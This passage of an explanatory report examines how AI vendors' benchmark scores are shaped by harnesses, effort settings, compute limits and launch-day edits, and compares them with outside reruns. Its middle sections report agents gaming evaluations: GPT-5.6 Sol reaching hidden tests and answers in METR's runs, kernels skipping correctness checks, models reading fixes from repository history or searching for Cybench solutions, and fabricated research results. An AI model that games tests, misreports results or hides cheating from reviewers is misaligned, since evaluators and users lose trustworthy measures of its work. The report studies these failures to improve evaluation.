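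The change also shrinks the differences between models. Opus 5 leads Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and by 3.6 in Meta's. An agent that completes most of a task but fails to send the last email gets most of the credit under partial-credit scoring and none under strict scoring. The strict score matters more to a business that wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

### A fresh run beside an old score

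Marie's main objection to these tables is that the company treats its own model better than its rivals. It gives the new model a fresh run with the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, and perhaps searches for the best configuration. For a rival, it may use an older score, or one from a lower setting or a harness that nobody adjusted for that model. The new model then has an advantage even if every number is accurate.

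The clearest example is FrontierCode, Cognition's coding test, which fails a solution if the agent changes files outside the task. OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction reduced out-of-scope edits by Fable 5.1, but it reported the model's score without one. OpenAI listed that score, 63.6%, beside Astra's 64.5%. OpenAI says the message resembles part of the instructions in its coding product and was not optimised for the test, but the message addresses a mistake that the test penalises heavily. Astra still scored below the older Fable 5, which had 64.9%.

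OpenAI also states that each of its scores is the highest at any reasoning effort. If effort made no difference on a test and repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of six runs, one at each effort level, would be about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone. Anthropic similarly reported Fable 5.1's FrontierCode score at medium effort, where it scored best. OpenAI copied that result, so on FrontierCode both companies' models are shown at their best effort level.

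Rerunning the rival's model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, and scored Fable 5 at 60.9%. Anthropic, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, scored the same model at 63.3%. Astra's 63.4% is 2.5 points above OpenAI's figure for Fable 5 and 0.1 above Anthropic's. OpenAI says it followed the test's intended procedure, which is a good reason to prefer its figure, but each company used its own model as the grader.

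Some choices worked against the company that made them. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on OSWorld with its safety filters on and scored any task where they intervened as zero. It also credited Sol with 19.6% on AutomationBench, higher than the 18.1% in OpenAI's own table. For the cybersecurity test ExploitGym, OpenAI listed the score of Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of Fable 5.1, which avoided failures that Fable's filters might have caused.

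### How computing resources move a Terminal-Bench score

Differences between the companies' machines can also change a score. When Anthropic removed the memory and processor limits in an early 2026 experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, one Claude model gained 6 points, and the share of runs that failed because of machine errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

Fewer crashes can explain only part of the gain. Between three times the recommended allowance and no limit, Anthropic saw machine errors fall by 1.6 points and successes rise by almost 4. More than half of that rise must therefore have come from runs that would otherwise have finished but failed the task.

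The effect of extra memory varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. That gain is still larger than Muse Spark's lead over Astra on DeepSWE, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the memory limits for its DeepSWE run. Anthropic's staff also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because the model answers more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this.

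Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the time and resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the tasks needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Agents now have eight hours for each task. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, leaving 66.

These changes seem to have worked. In Anthropic's own runs on version 4.0, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5 scored 42.0%, compared with 51.8% and 44.5% on the public leaderboard. Anthropic considers both differences within the noise. The company was closely involved in the test. Gian Segato, who wrote its study of computing limits, also ran the calibration for version 4.0, and Anthropic and OpenAI both help pay for the leaderboard runs. Generous limits shouldn't favour either company, and anyone can download the tasks and check.

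A fixed specification helps only if companies use the same version. Meta reported results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Muse Spark and Sol tied at 88.8% and Opus 5 scored 86.7%. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives Google's model 90.8% on that version, higher than all three. On version 4.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1%, Sol scored 37.3% and Opus 5 scored over 50%. Marie found the 19.1% among Google's launch figures, so Google did not hide it. But a reader who saw only the version 2.1 scores would think Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best of the four models.

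In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the fixes as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. A table that mixed the two versions could therefore have shown a large lead that would disappear if both models were tested on the same version.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show readers which scores they can still compare. When the first number changes, testers have to run everything again. When only the second changes, they can regrade stored runs, and a change in the third leaves existing scores valid.

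### Scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI's table also changed after publication. The company published its Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon with different scores on five tests. Forlini found the changes for Fortune by comparing archived copies of the page. The last column below comes from a later copy.

| Test | Model | First version | After the edits | Later copy |
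|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
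| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Four of the eight changes made Astra look better, either by raising its score or by lowering another model's. The other four raised the scores of Sol or the Claude models. TNW still thought the changes mostly favoured Astra. The largest change, Fable 5.1's drop on FrontierMath, did favour Astra, doubling its lead from about 10 points to 20.

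OpenAI later reversed five of the eight changes. The remaining three raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and the two Claude models' scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points. OpenAI also seems to have raised two older Claude scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Marie quotes 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5 from the launch table, while the later copy has 44.5% and 52.6%. The page therefore ended up slightly more favorable to Anthropic than the first version. But most people could not open the first version, so on launch day they saw Astra's temporary 20-point lead in mathematics.

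OpenAI first blamed the page's withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage. It later told Forlini that it had withdrawn the page for a reason that was unrelated to the scores and that it could not disclose. It said the edits were fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform, and that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. Separate research teams produce the scores and send them to a central team for publication.

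This explanation is plausible for most of the edits. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, which has only 41 private problems, went from 36 solved to 32, then 34, and back to 36. Chance could make two runs differ by four problems, but it would not explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another, and the company has not said where the lower figures came from.

The ExploitBench edit is better documented, but OpenAI's explanations are hard to reconcile. The test asks a model to exploit 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser. OpenAI told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In a footnote on the later page, OpenAI attributes the restored 5.5% to the test's 300-turn limit, which customers would not face, and says Sol scores 11.5% when it hits fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times the 5.5% in the table and just over three times the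 11.5% in the footnote.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They told Forlini that a company can very quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that this helps its marketing. They also criticised OpenAI's technical report for giving barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. If there were 500 questions, a drop from 4.2% to 2% would mean 10 errors instead of 21, which could be partly luck, but with 5,000 it would almost certainly reflect a real change in the model or the test.

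Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits. He told Forlini that the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. That can explain changes to the scores of a company's own new model, but not to those of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had already released. The HealthBench scores may have changed because OpenAI had run the Claude models itself and was still adjusting the procedure.

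Chen would like companies that revise a published score to say what changed in the test. OpenAI's footnote on ExploitBench nearly does this, although it doesn't mention that the figure in the table had changed twice. The later page has no such note for FrontierMath, where the temporary change was largest.

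## GPT-5.6 Sol and METR: a score that depends on how cheating is counted

In the cases so far, people moved the scores by choosing tasks, graders and settings. An agent can also raise its own score by finding a way to pass a task without doing the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw this in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR's highest estimate of what Sol could do was about 24 times its lowest, because the estimates differed in how they counted the runs in which Sol had cheated.

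### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model is likely to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success to the human time. In simple form, the curve is

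chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. Only five of them take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. If a model succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 64 hours when b is 1 and 256 hours when b is 0.5, and five long tasks are too few to determine which value of b is right. Choices in the analysis matter more as models reach this range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting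 in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

### Three estimates for Sol

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to get a better result. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people check those runs before METR changes a score. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness, but did not publish the rate. In some runs, Sol obtained information about a task's hidden tests or expected answer.

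METR normally counts a cheated run as a failure. For Sol, it also tried the two alternatives.

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would have put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

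Counting the cheated runs as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Excluding them is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR's usual rule of counting cheated runs as failures makes sense from a customer's point of view, because the work wasn't done properly. But it can understate or overstate a model's ability. A model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without one, so 11.3 hours may be too low. If reviewers miss a cheated run, however, it counts as a success, so a model that hides its cheating better gets a longer time horizon. METR found Sol's misbehaviour fairly easy to see, but raised a related safety concern that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to evade detection.

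METR also thinks that how often a model cheats depends partly on the instructions in the harness and the exact wording of the task.

METR had no usable estimate of its own, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. This partial dependence on the vendor's numbers probably did little harm here, because any cheating on those other tests would have made Sol look stronger than it was. R&D World notes that OpenAI's own report on the model also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

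*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR update on public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### OpenAI's approval of the post

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. It added in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

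This reverses the arrangement at the TPC, where a vendor needed an auditor's approval before it could publicise a database result. The post is unflattering to OpenAI, and this supports METR's account of a light review. But the public sees only the posts that a company has approved, so one critical post is weak evidence that a more damaging one would be approved.

METR had attached the same note about this condition to its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In September, Anthropic could also review and edit METR's (2026) summary about Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final text.

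### Sakana AI's speed claims

Evaluators can count cheated runs only if somebody notices them. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. The company claimed that some of the agent's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user then examined some of the kernels and found that a flaw in the test had let the system avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases.

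The agent improves its kernels by generating many versions, timing them and building on the good ones. If a flaw lets a program skip the calculation and still pass, that program will be extremely fast, and the search will keep it even if nobody at Sakana AI intends this. The company apologised for its oversight in a statement printed in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* and promised to revise the paper.

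The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an agent's results on 200 tasks from the public test KernelBench. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times after tasks with loopholes were excluded. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and just three false results of 100 times among 200 tasks would raise an average of 1.49 to about 3.

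The test was partly to blame. Lange and colleagues mention that METR had found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, including slow reference programs that were easy to beat. KernelBench's maintainers have since tightened the test, and Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how to check whether a claimed speedup is plausible. Sakana AI built its own stricter test, which runs each kernel on varied inputs, and reports speedups of up to 2.5 times on it.

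### Answers in the repository history

The coding model IQuest-Coder drew attention because it seemed to beat much larger models on SWE-bench Verified with only 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Its makers first reported a score of 81.4%. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer known as Xeophon then discovered that the test environment contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the bug report. The model had read existing fixes in that history.

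The makers had used outdated copies of the test environment. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, they reran the test in the official one and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The two scores differ by only 26 of the 500 tasks, but that changed the model's rank. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, so the first score would have put IQuest-Coder ahead of it. The corrected score ties with Gemini 3 Pro and is just below GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

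Programmers routinely read a project's history, but on this test that history contains the answers. Epoch AI deletes the later history, as Cognition did for Devin, and cuts off network access.

### Two audits of Cybench

Cybench is a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions. The agent solves each one by finding a secret string. Competitors and organisers have posted solutions to many of them online. Two audits of agents on Cybench found very different rates of cheating.

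In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a review of old test logs by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. They found that cheating had produced the solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and at least 4.8% of the logs from an internal test of exploiting known software flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, looking up later code had produced the solution in at least 0.1% of the logs, and tampering with checks had done so in at least 0.2%.

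In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues ran 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks. They found cheating in 78 of the 210 passes, or 37.1%. The average pass rate was 41.5%, and it fell to 26.1% when they counted only passes without any sign of cheating.

The two rates differ partly because CAISI divided by all runs, while Kouremetis and colleagues divided by successful runs only. Dividing their 78 cheated passes by all 506 runs gives 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's 0.3%.

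CAISI also used a narrower definition, counting a run only if cheating led directly to the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent had searched for the particular puzzle or competition, even if nobody could confirm that it had found the answer. Some of their 78 passes may be honest solutions that followed a useless search. CAISI also saw far more attempts to cheat than successes, but left the failed attempts out of its percentages.

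The agents also had different opportunities to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every agent dedicated tools for searching and reading the web, whereas the agents CAISI caught had reached the internet through general programming tools. In the July study's main condition, 96.4% of the cheating involved web searches. CAISI's logs also came from older models. CAISI found three cases of cheating by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models. Both audits included DeepSeek's R1-0528 and found no cheating in its Cybench passes, though it had no passes in the July study's main condition.

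CAISI may have missed some cases of cheating. Three AI models reviewed each log, and CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) reports only detections with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. People then checked the successful cases. Kouremetis and colleagues found that an AI reviewer overlooked signs of cheating in long logs, so they added a search for suspicious patterns and sent unresolved disagreements to a person.

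The main condition of the July study had no rule against looking up answers, and the agents were allowed to use a search engine. "Cheating" is therefore a harsh word for some of what they did, although a copied answer is still not evidence of hacking skill. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the agents to solve the puzzles legitimately, the share of passes that involved cheating fell from 37.1% to 14.7%. With a list of prohibited actions and a threat of automatic failure, it fell to 5.9%.

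A third set of tests also suggests that rules matter. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked on the institute's cybersecurity tasks, which have rules, tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 tried in about 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the July study, it tried on 56.5% of tasks with no rule, 30.4% with the milder instruction and 8.7% with the severe one. The tasks differ, but the British figure is much closer to the July results with a rule than to the result without one.

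CAISI's 0.3% is a minimum for older agents with less convenient web access, and 37.1% is close to a maximum for newer agents with a search engine and no rule. A vendor that runs Cybench with web access and no rule should worry about the higher figure.

### How much of a cheated score is false

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, but their other results suggest that the score without cheating lies between the two. The share of tasks solved cleanly rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the milder instruction and to 34.4% with the severe one. Each instruction closed more than half of the gap, presumably because models that could no longer copy answers worked some of them out.

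The table shows how many of the 23 tasks each model passed. It covers the four models with the most passes and GPT-5.4, whose score shrank the most.

| Model | All passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, milder rule | Clean passes, severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
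| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

By the study's own measure, cheating inflated Opus 4.8's score 2.4 times, from 8 tasks to 19. But with a one-paragraph instruction, the same model solved 20 tasks without cheating, so its original 19 was a fair estimate of what it could do, even though it had cheated on 11 of them. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the study warns against drawing conclusions from differences of four tasks or fewer. The jump from 8 to 20 is well beyond that margin, but most of the changes in rank among the top four are not.

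Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose avoiding this confusion by asking whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and how much it raised the score compared with an attempt at the same task without the shortcut. Opus 4.8 used shortcuts very often, but they changed its total by between zero and about five tasks. The same could be true of Sol, but METR did not publish a rerun with the loopholes closed.

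Kouremetis works for Dreadnode, a security company that ran the study on its own platform and has an interest in showing that agents need monitoring. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the company's shorter version of the study, is more dramatic than the paper. It reports that anti-cheating instructions backfired on four models, whereas the paper attributes such increases in cheating to normal variation between runs.

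### What a vendor owes its readers

A vendor whose agent found a loophole has not necessarily deceived anyone. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that the model meant to deceive, and there is even less reason to assume intent by staff who never saw the run. But the vendor decides what its agent can access and what instructions it gets, and it is usually the only one with the logs, so publishing a score without reading them is the vendor's mistake.

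Asking agents whether they cheated is no substitute for checking their logs. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. CAISI encourages evaluators to search their logs with AI tools and to explain how they did so when they report results. Kouremetis and colleagues looked for such checks in vendors' reports. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all tested their models' hacking skills, but none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as "saturated" because Claude Opus 4.6 had pass rates near 100%. In its report on Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded cheated runs from its coding scores but did not report a similar check on its cybersecurity scores.

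At a minimum, a vendor could state whether the agent had access to the web or a project's later history, what the rules were, and how many passes its reviewers flagged. It could then report two scores, one counting the flagged runs as passes and one counting them as failures, as METR did for Sol. If the two scores are close, readers can ignore the issue. If they are far apart, neither is a good estimate of honest performance, and the vendor should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. IQuest-Coder's makers reran their test, but only after an outsider found the fault.

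Outsiders caught the errors in both of the failed announcements. They could inspect the kernels Sakana AI had released, which they couldn't have done if the company had published only a percentage. Corrections should also stay visible. SPEC left the disputed Intel results online with a note explaining the problem, but the project page for Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* has only the revised paper's abstract and a link to the paper, with no mention of the original claim.

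A company that removes cheated passes lowers its own score, while a rival that doesn't check for cheating keeps its full total. Unless a benchmark's rules require the same review from everyone, the more honest company can drop in the ranking because it checked.

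## What outside evaluators find when they run the tests themselves

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on one model from each of eight developers and compared the results with the developers' own scores. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI took this as a sign that systematic overestimation by developers is rare.

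The check could have missed a small bias. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points to stand out. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so the one used for comparison came from a third party. Six of the other seven scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That average has a standard error of about one point, so the difference could be due to chance or a slight general bias, but an industry-wide inflation of five points would have been obvious.

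A question test leaves a vendor few choices. The model picks a letter and a program compares it with the key, so the vendor has no tools to supply, time limits to set or crashes to explain. The vendor could still ask each question many times and submit the most common answer, but Epoch AI found no evidence of that. It could also adjust the prompt, which matters more on some question tests than on others. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reports that the Chinese model's scores on competition mathematics were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by its developer, which only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level.

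### 21,730 runs under one system

Agent tests involve many more choices. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton-led team built software that can run any agent on any of nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The software spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines and records each model call and its cost. The team carried out 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000. In earlier work, it had found only two of the nine benchmarks where anyone had tested at least four of these models with the same harness.

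The team's results show how much scores depend on the tester's choices, though it did not set out to check vendors' figures. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser Use's harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Raising the reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so if a vendor reports the score from its best effort level, that score may be high by chance.

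The team also had a language model search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and failures, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases, agents found the answers to a web-research test online, either in the published data set or in a paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests. In the customer-service tasks, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, a mistake that loses an agent no more points than giving up.

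Other problems, visible in the logs but not in the percentages alone, could have lowered scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway. The instructions for the web-research test also told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was not sure enough.

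### Vendor scores beside outside runs

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tested several vendors' models on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives results for a common harness, Terminus-2, which provides only a terminal. To validate the setup, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

Artificial Analysis tests coding models inside their makers' products, with three attempts per task. Its results for September's models appear in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and on a comparison page, *Claude Code 与 Muse Code*. It also runs some of the same tests for a general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index.

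In the table, "other setup" means Terminus-2 for CAIS and the Intelligence Index for Artificial Analysis, which rounds its scores to whole numbers.

| Test | Model | Vendor's score | Outside score, maker's own product | Outside score, other setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
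| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |
| DeepSWE | Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | 72% | – |
| DeepSWE | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 68% | – |
| DeepSWE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 64% | – |
| SWE-Atlas (questions about code) | Muse Spark 1.3 | 59.4% | 59% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 88.8% | – | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 56% | 59% |
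| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 55% | – |

The vendor's figure is higher than the outside evaluator's in 10 of the 12 rows when we use the outside score for the maker's own product wherever there is one. The gap averages 1.6 points across all 12 rows, and the largest is 6.1. Using the other setup wherever possible raises the average to 4.0 points. These averages are only a rough guide, because the rows are not a random sample and several concern the same model. They suggest that vendors' agent scores usually err in the vendor's favour, and that the size of the error depends heavily on the outsider's harness.

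The figures in the DeepSWE rows may not be directly comparable. Artificial Analysis and Meta both used version 1.1, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures may come from version 1.0, which has the same tasks in different test environments.

CAIS's results for OpenAI's models show how much of a gap can come from the harness. GPT-5.4 nano scored 15 points below OpenAI's figure with Terminus-2, but only 0.3 points below it with Codex. For GPT-5.4, switching to Codex closed 4.2 points of a 7.2-point gap. The remaining three points may be due to chance or to looser limits in OpenAI's run. CAIS had also hidden each project's history and blocked GitHub, because it had caught agents looking up the existing fixes. If OpenAI didn't block these lookups, some of its extra points may have come from copied answers.

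Changing the harness also changed which company was ahead. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the vendors' own figures, but Opus 4.6 led by 6.2 points with Terminus-2.

OpenAI's launch table put Astra 1.4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on DeepSWE. But in Artificial Analysis's runs, Astra scored four points lower than Sol (68% against 72%). OpenAI had reported Astra's best result at any effort level, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

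Muse Spark held up better, although MindStudio's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3* points out that the model was missing from the public DeepSWE leaderboard. Meta had tested it with a simple open-source harness, according to Tenten, while Artificial Analysis used Meta's own product. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* objects that Meta's best scores came from a "max" setting that most customers could not yet use. The setting made no real difference on DeepSWE, where Artificial Analysis measured 73% for the available setting and 72% for max. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the available setting scored 17% and max scored 32%.

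### Outside evaluators who disagree

Two independent results can differ more from each other than a vendor's score differs from an outside rerun. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 91.4%, while Vals AI, another testing firm, reported 85.0% in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both firms allowed Anthropic to pass requests flagged by Fable's safety filters to an older Claude model. Vals AI also calculated a stricter score of 79.0%, counting every task an older model had helped with as a failure.

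The rival vendors listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about 74% on DeepSWE in their launch tables. Artificial Analysis got only 63% when it ran the model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product.

Artificial Analysis also publishes two sets of Terminal-Bench 4.0 results that rank Astra and Fable 5.1 in opposite orders. Astra leads by 59% to 52% in its Intelligence Index, while Fable 5.1 leads by 58% to 56% in its index of coding products. Both results can be right, because they measure the models in different software.

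The table omits one apparent gap because it is too uncertain. Google reported 73.7% on DeepSWE for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Artificial Analysis' *Antigravity SDK vs. Claude Code* lists 61%, but on version 1.0 of the test. Fable 5.1's score changed by only two points between the two versions, so that difference alone probably doesn't explain a 13-point gap.

### Tests the vendor did not choose

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's published results suggested that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two disagreed mainly about which tests to count. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score and did not accuse the company of misreporting anything.

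The model scored slightly below Opus 4.6 on public tests, with 90% against 91% on GPQA and 74% against 79% on SWE-bench Verified. The gap was much wider on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, with 46% against 63% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 44% against 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which an agent rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

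This pattern may have arisen because DeepSeek reported the tests that suited its model, because the training data included material from the public tests, or because the model is weaker at unfamiliar work. Rerunning only the tests on DeepSeek's own list would have found little wrong. CAISI made a similar comparison in its later report on GLM-5.2. The developer, Z.ai, placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

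### How calibration works

A single score from an unfamiliar setup is hard to interpret. Evaluators can calibrate it by running known reference systems under the same protocol and comparing the scores.

An outside evaluator first sets the tasks, their version, the harness and the limits, then checks that the setup works. CAISI gives every agent the same simple harness and a token budget for each task. It reproduced the developers' GPQA scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which showed that it was running the models correctly on its own servers. That check cannot validate the agent harness, because GPQA doesn't use one. CAIS ran a check more relevant to agents by trying to reproduce an agent score in the vendor's own product.

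Next, the evaluator runs the new system and the reference systems in the same way, with enough tasks or repeated attempts to estimate the error. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5, with standard errors of 2.0 and 1.8 points. The 5.7-point gap is about twice its standard error of 2.7 points (the square root of 2.0² + 1.8²), so it is probably real. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.6% with a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too close to GLM-5.2's score to rank the two. All the models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could reduce the uncertainty in these comparisons.

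To combine many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assumes that every model has an ability θ, that every task has a difficulty δ, and that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

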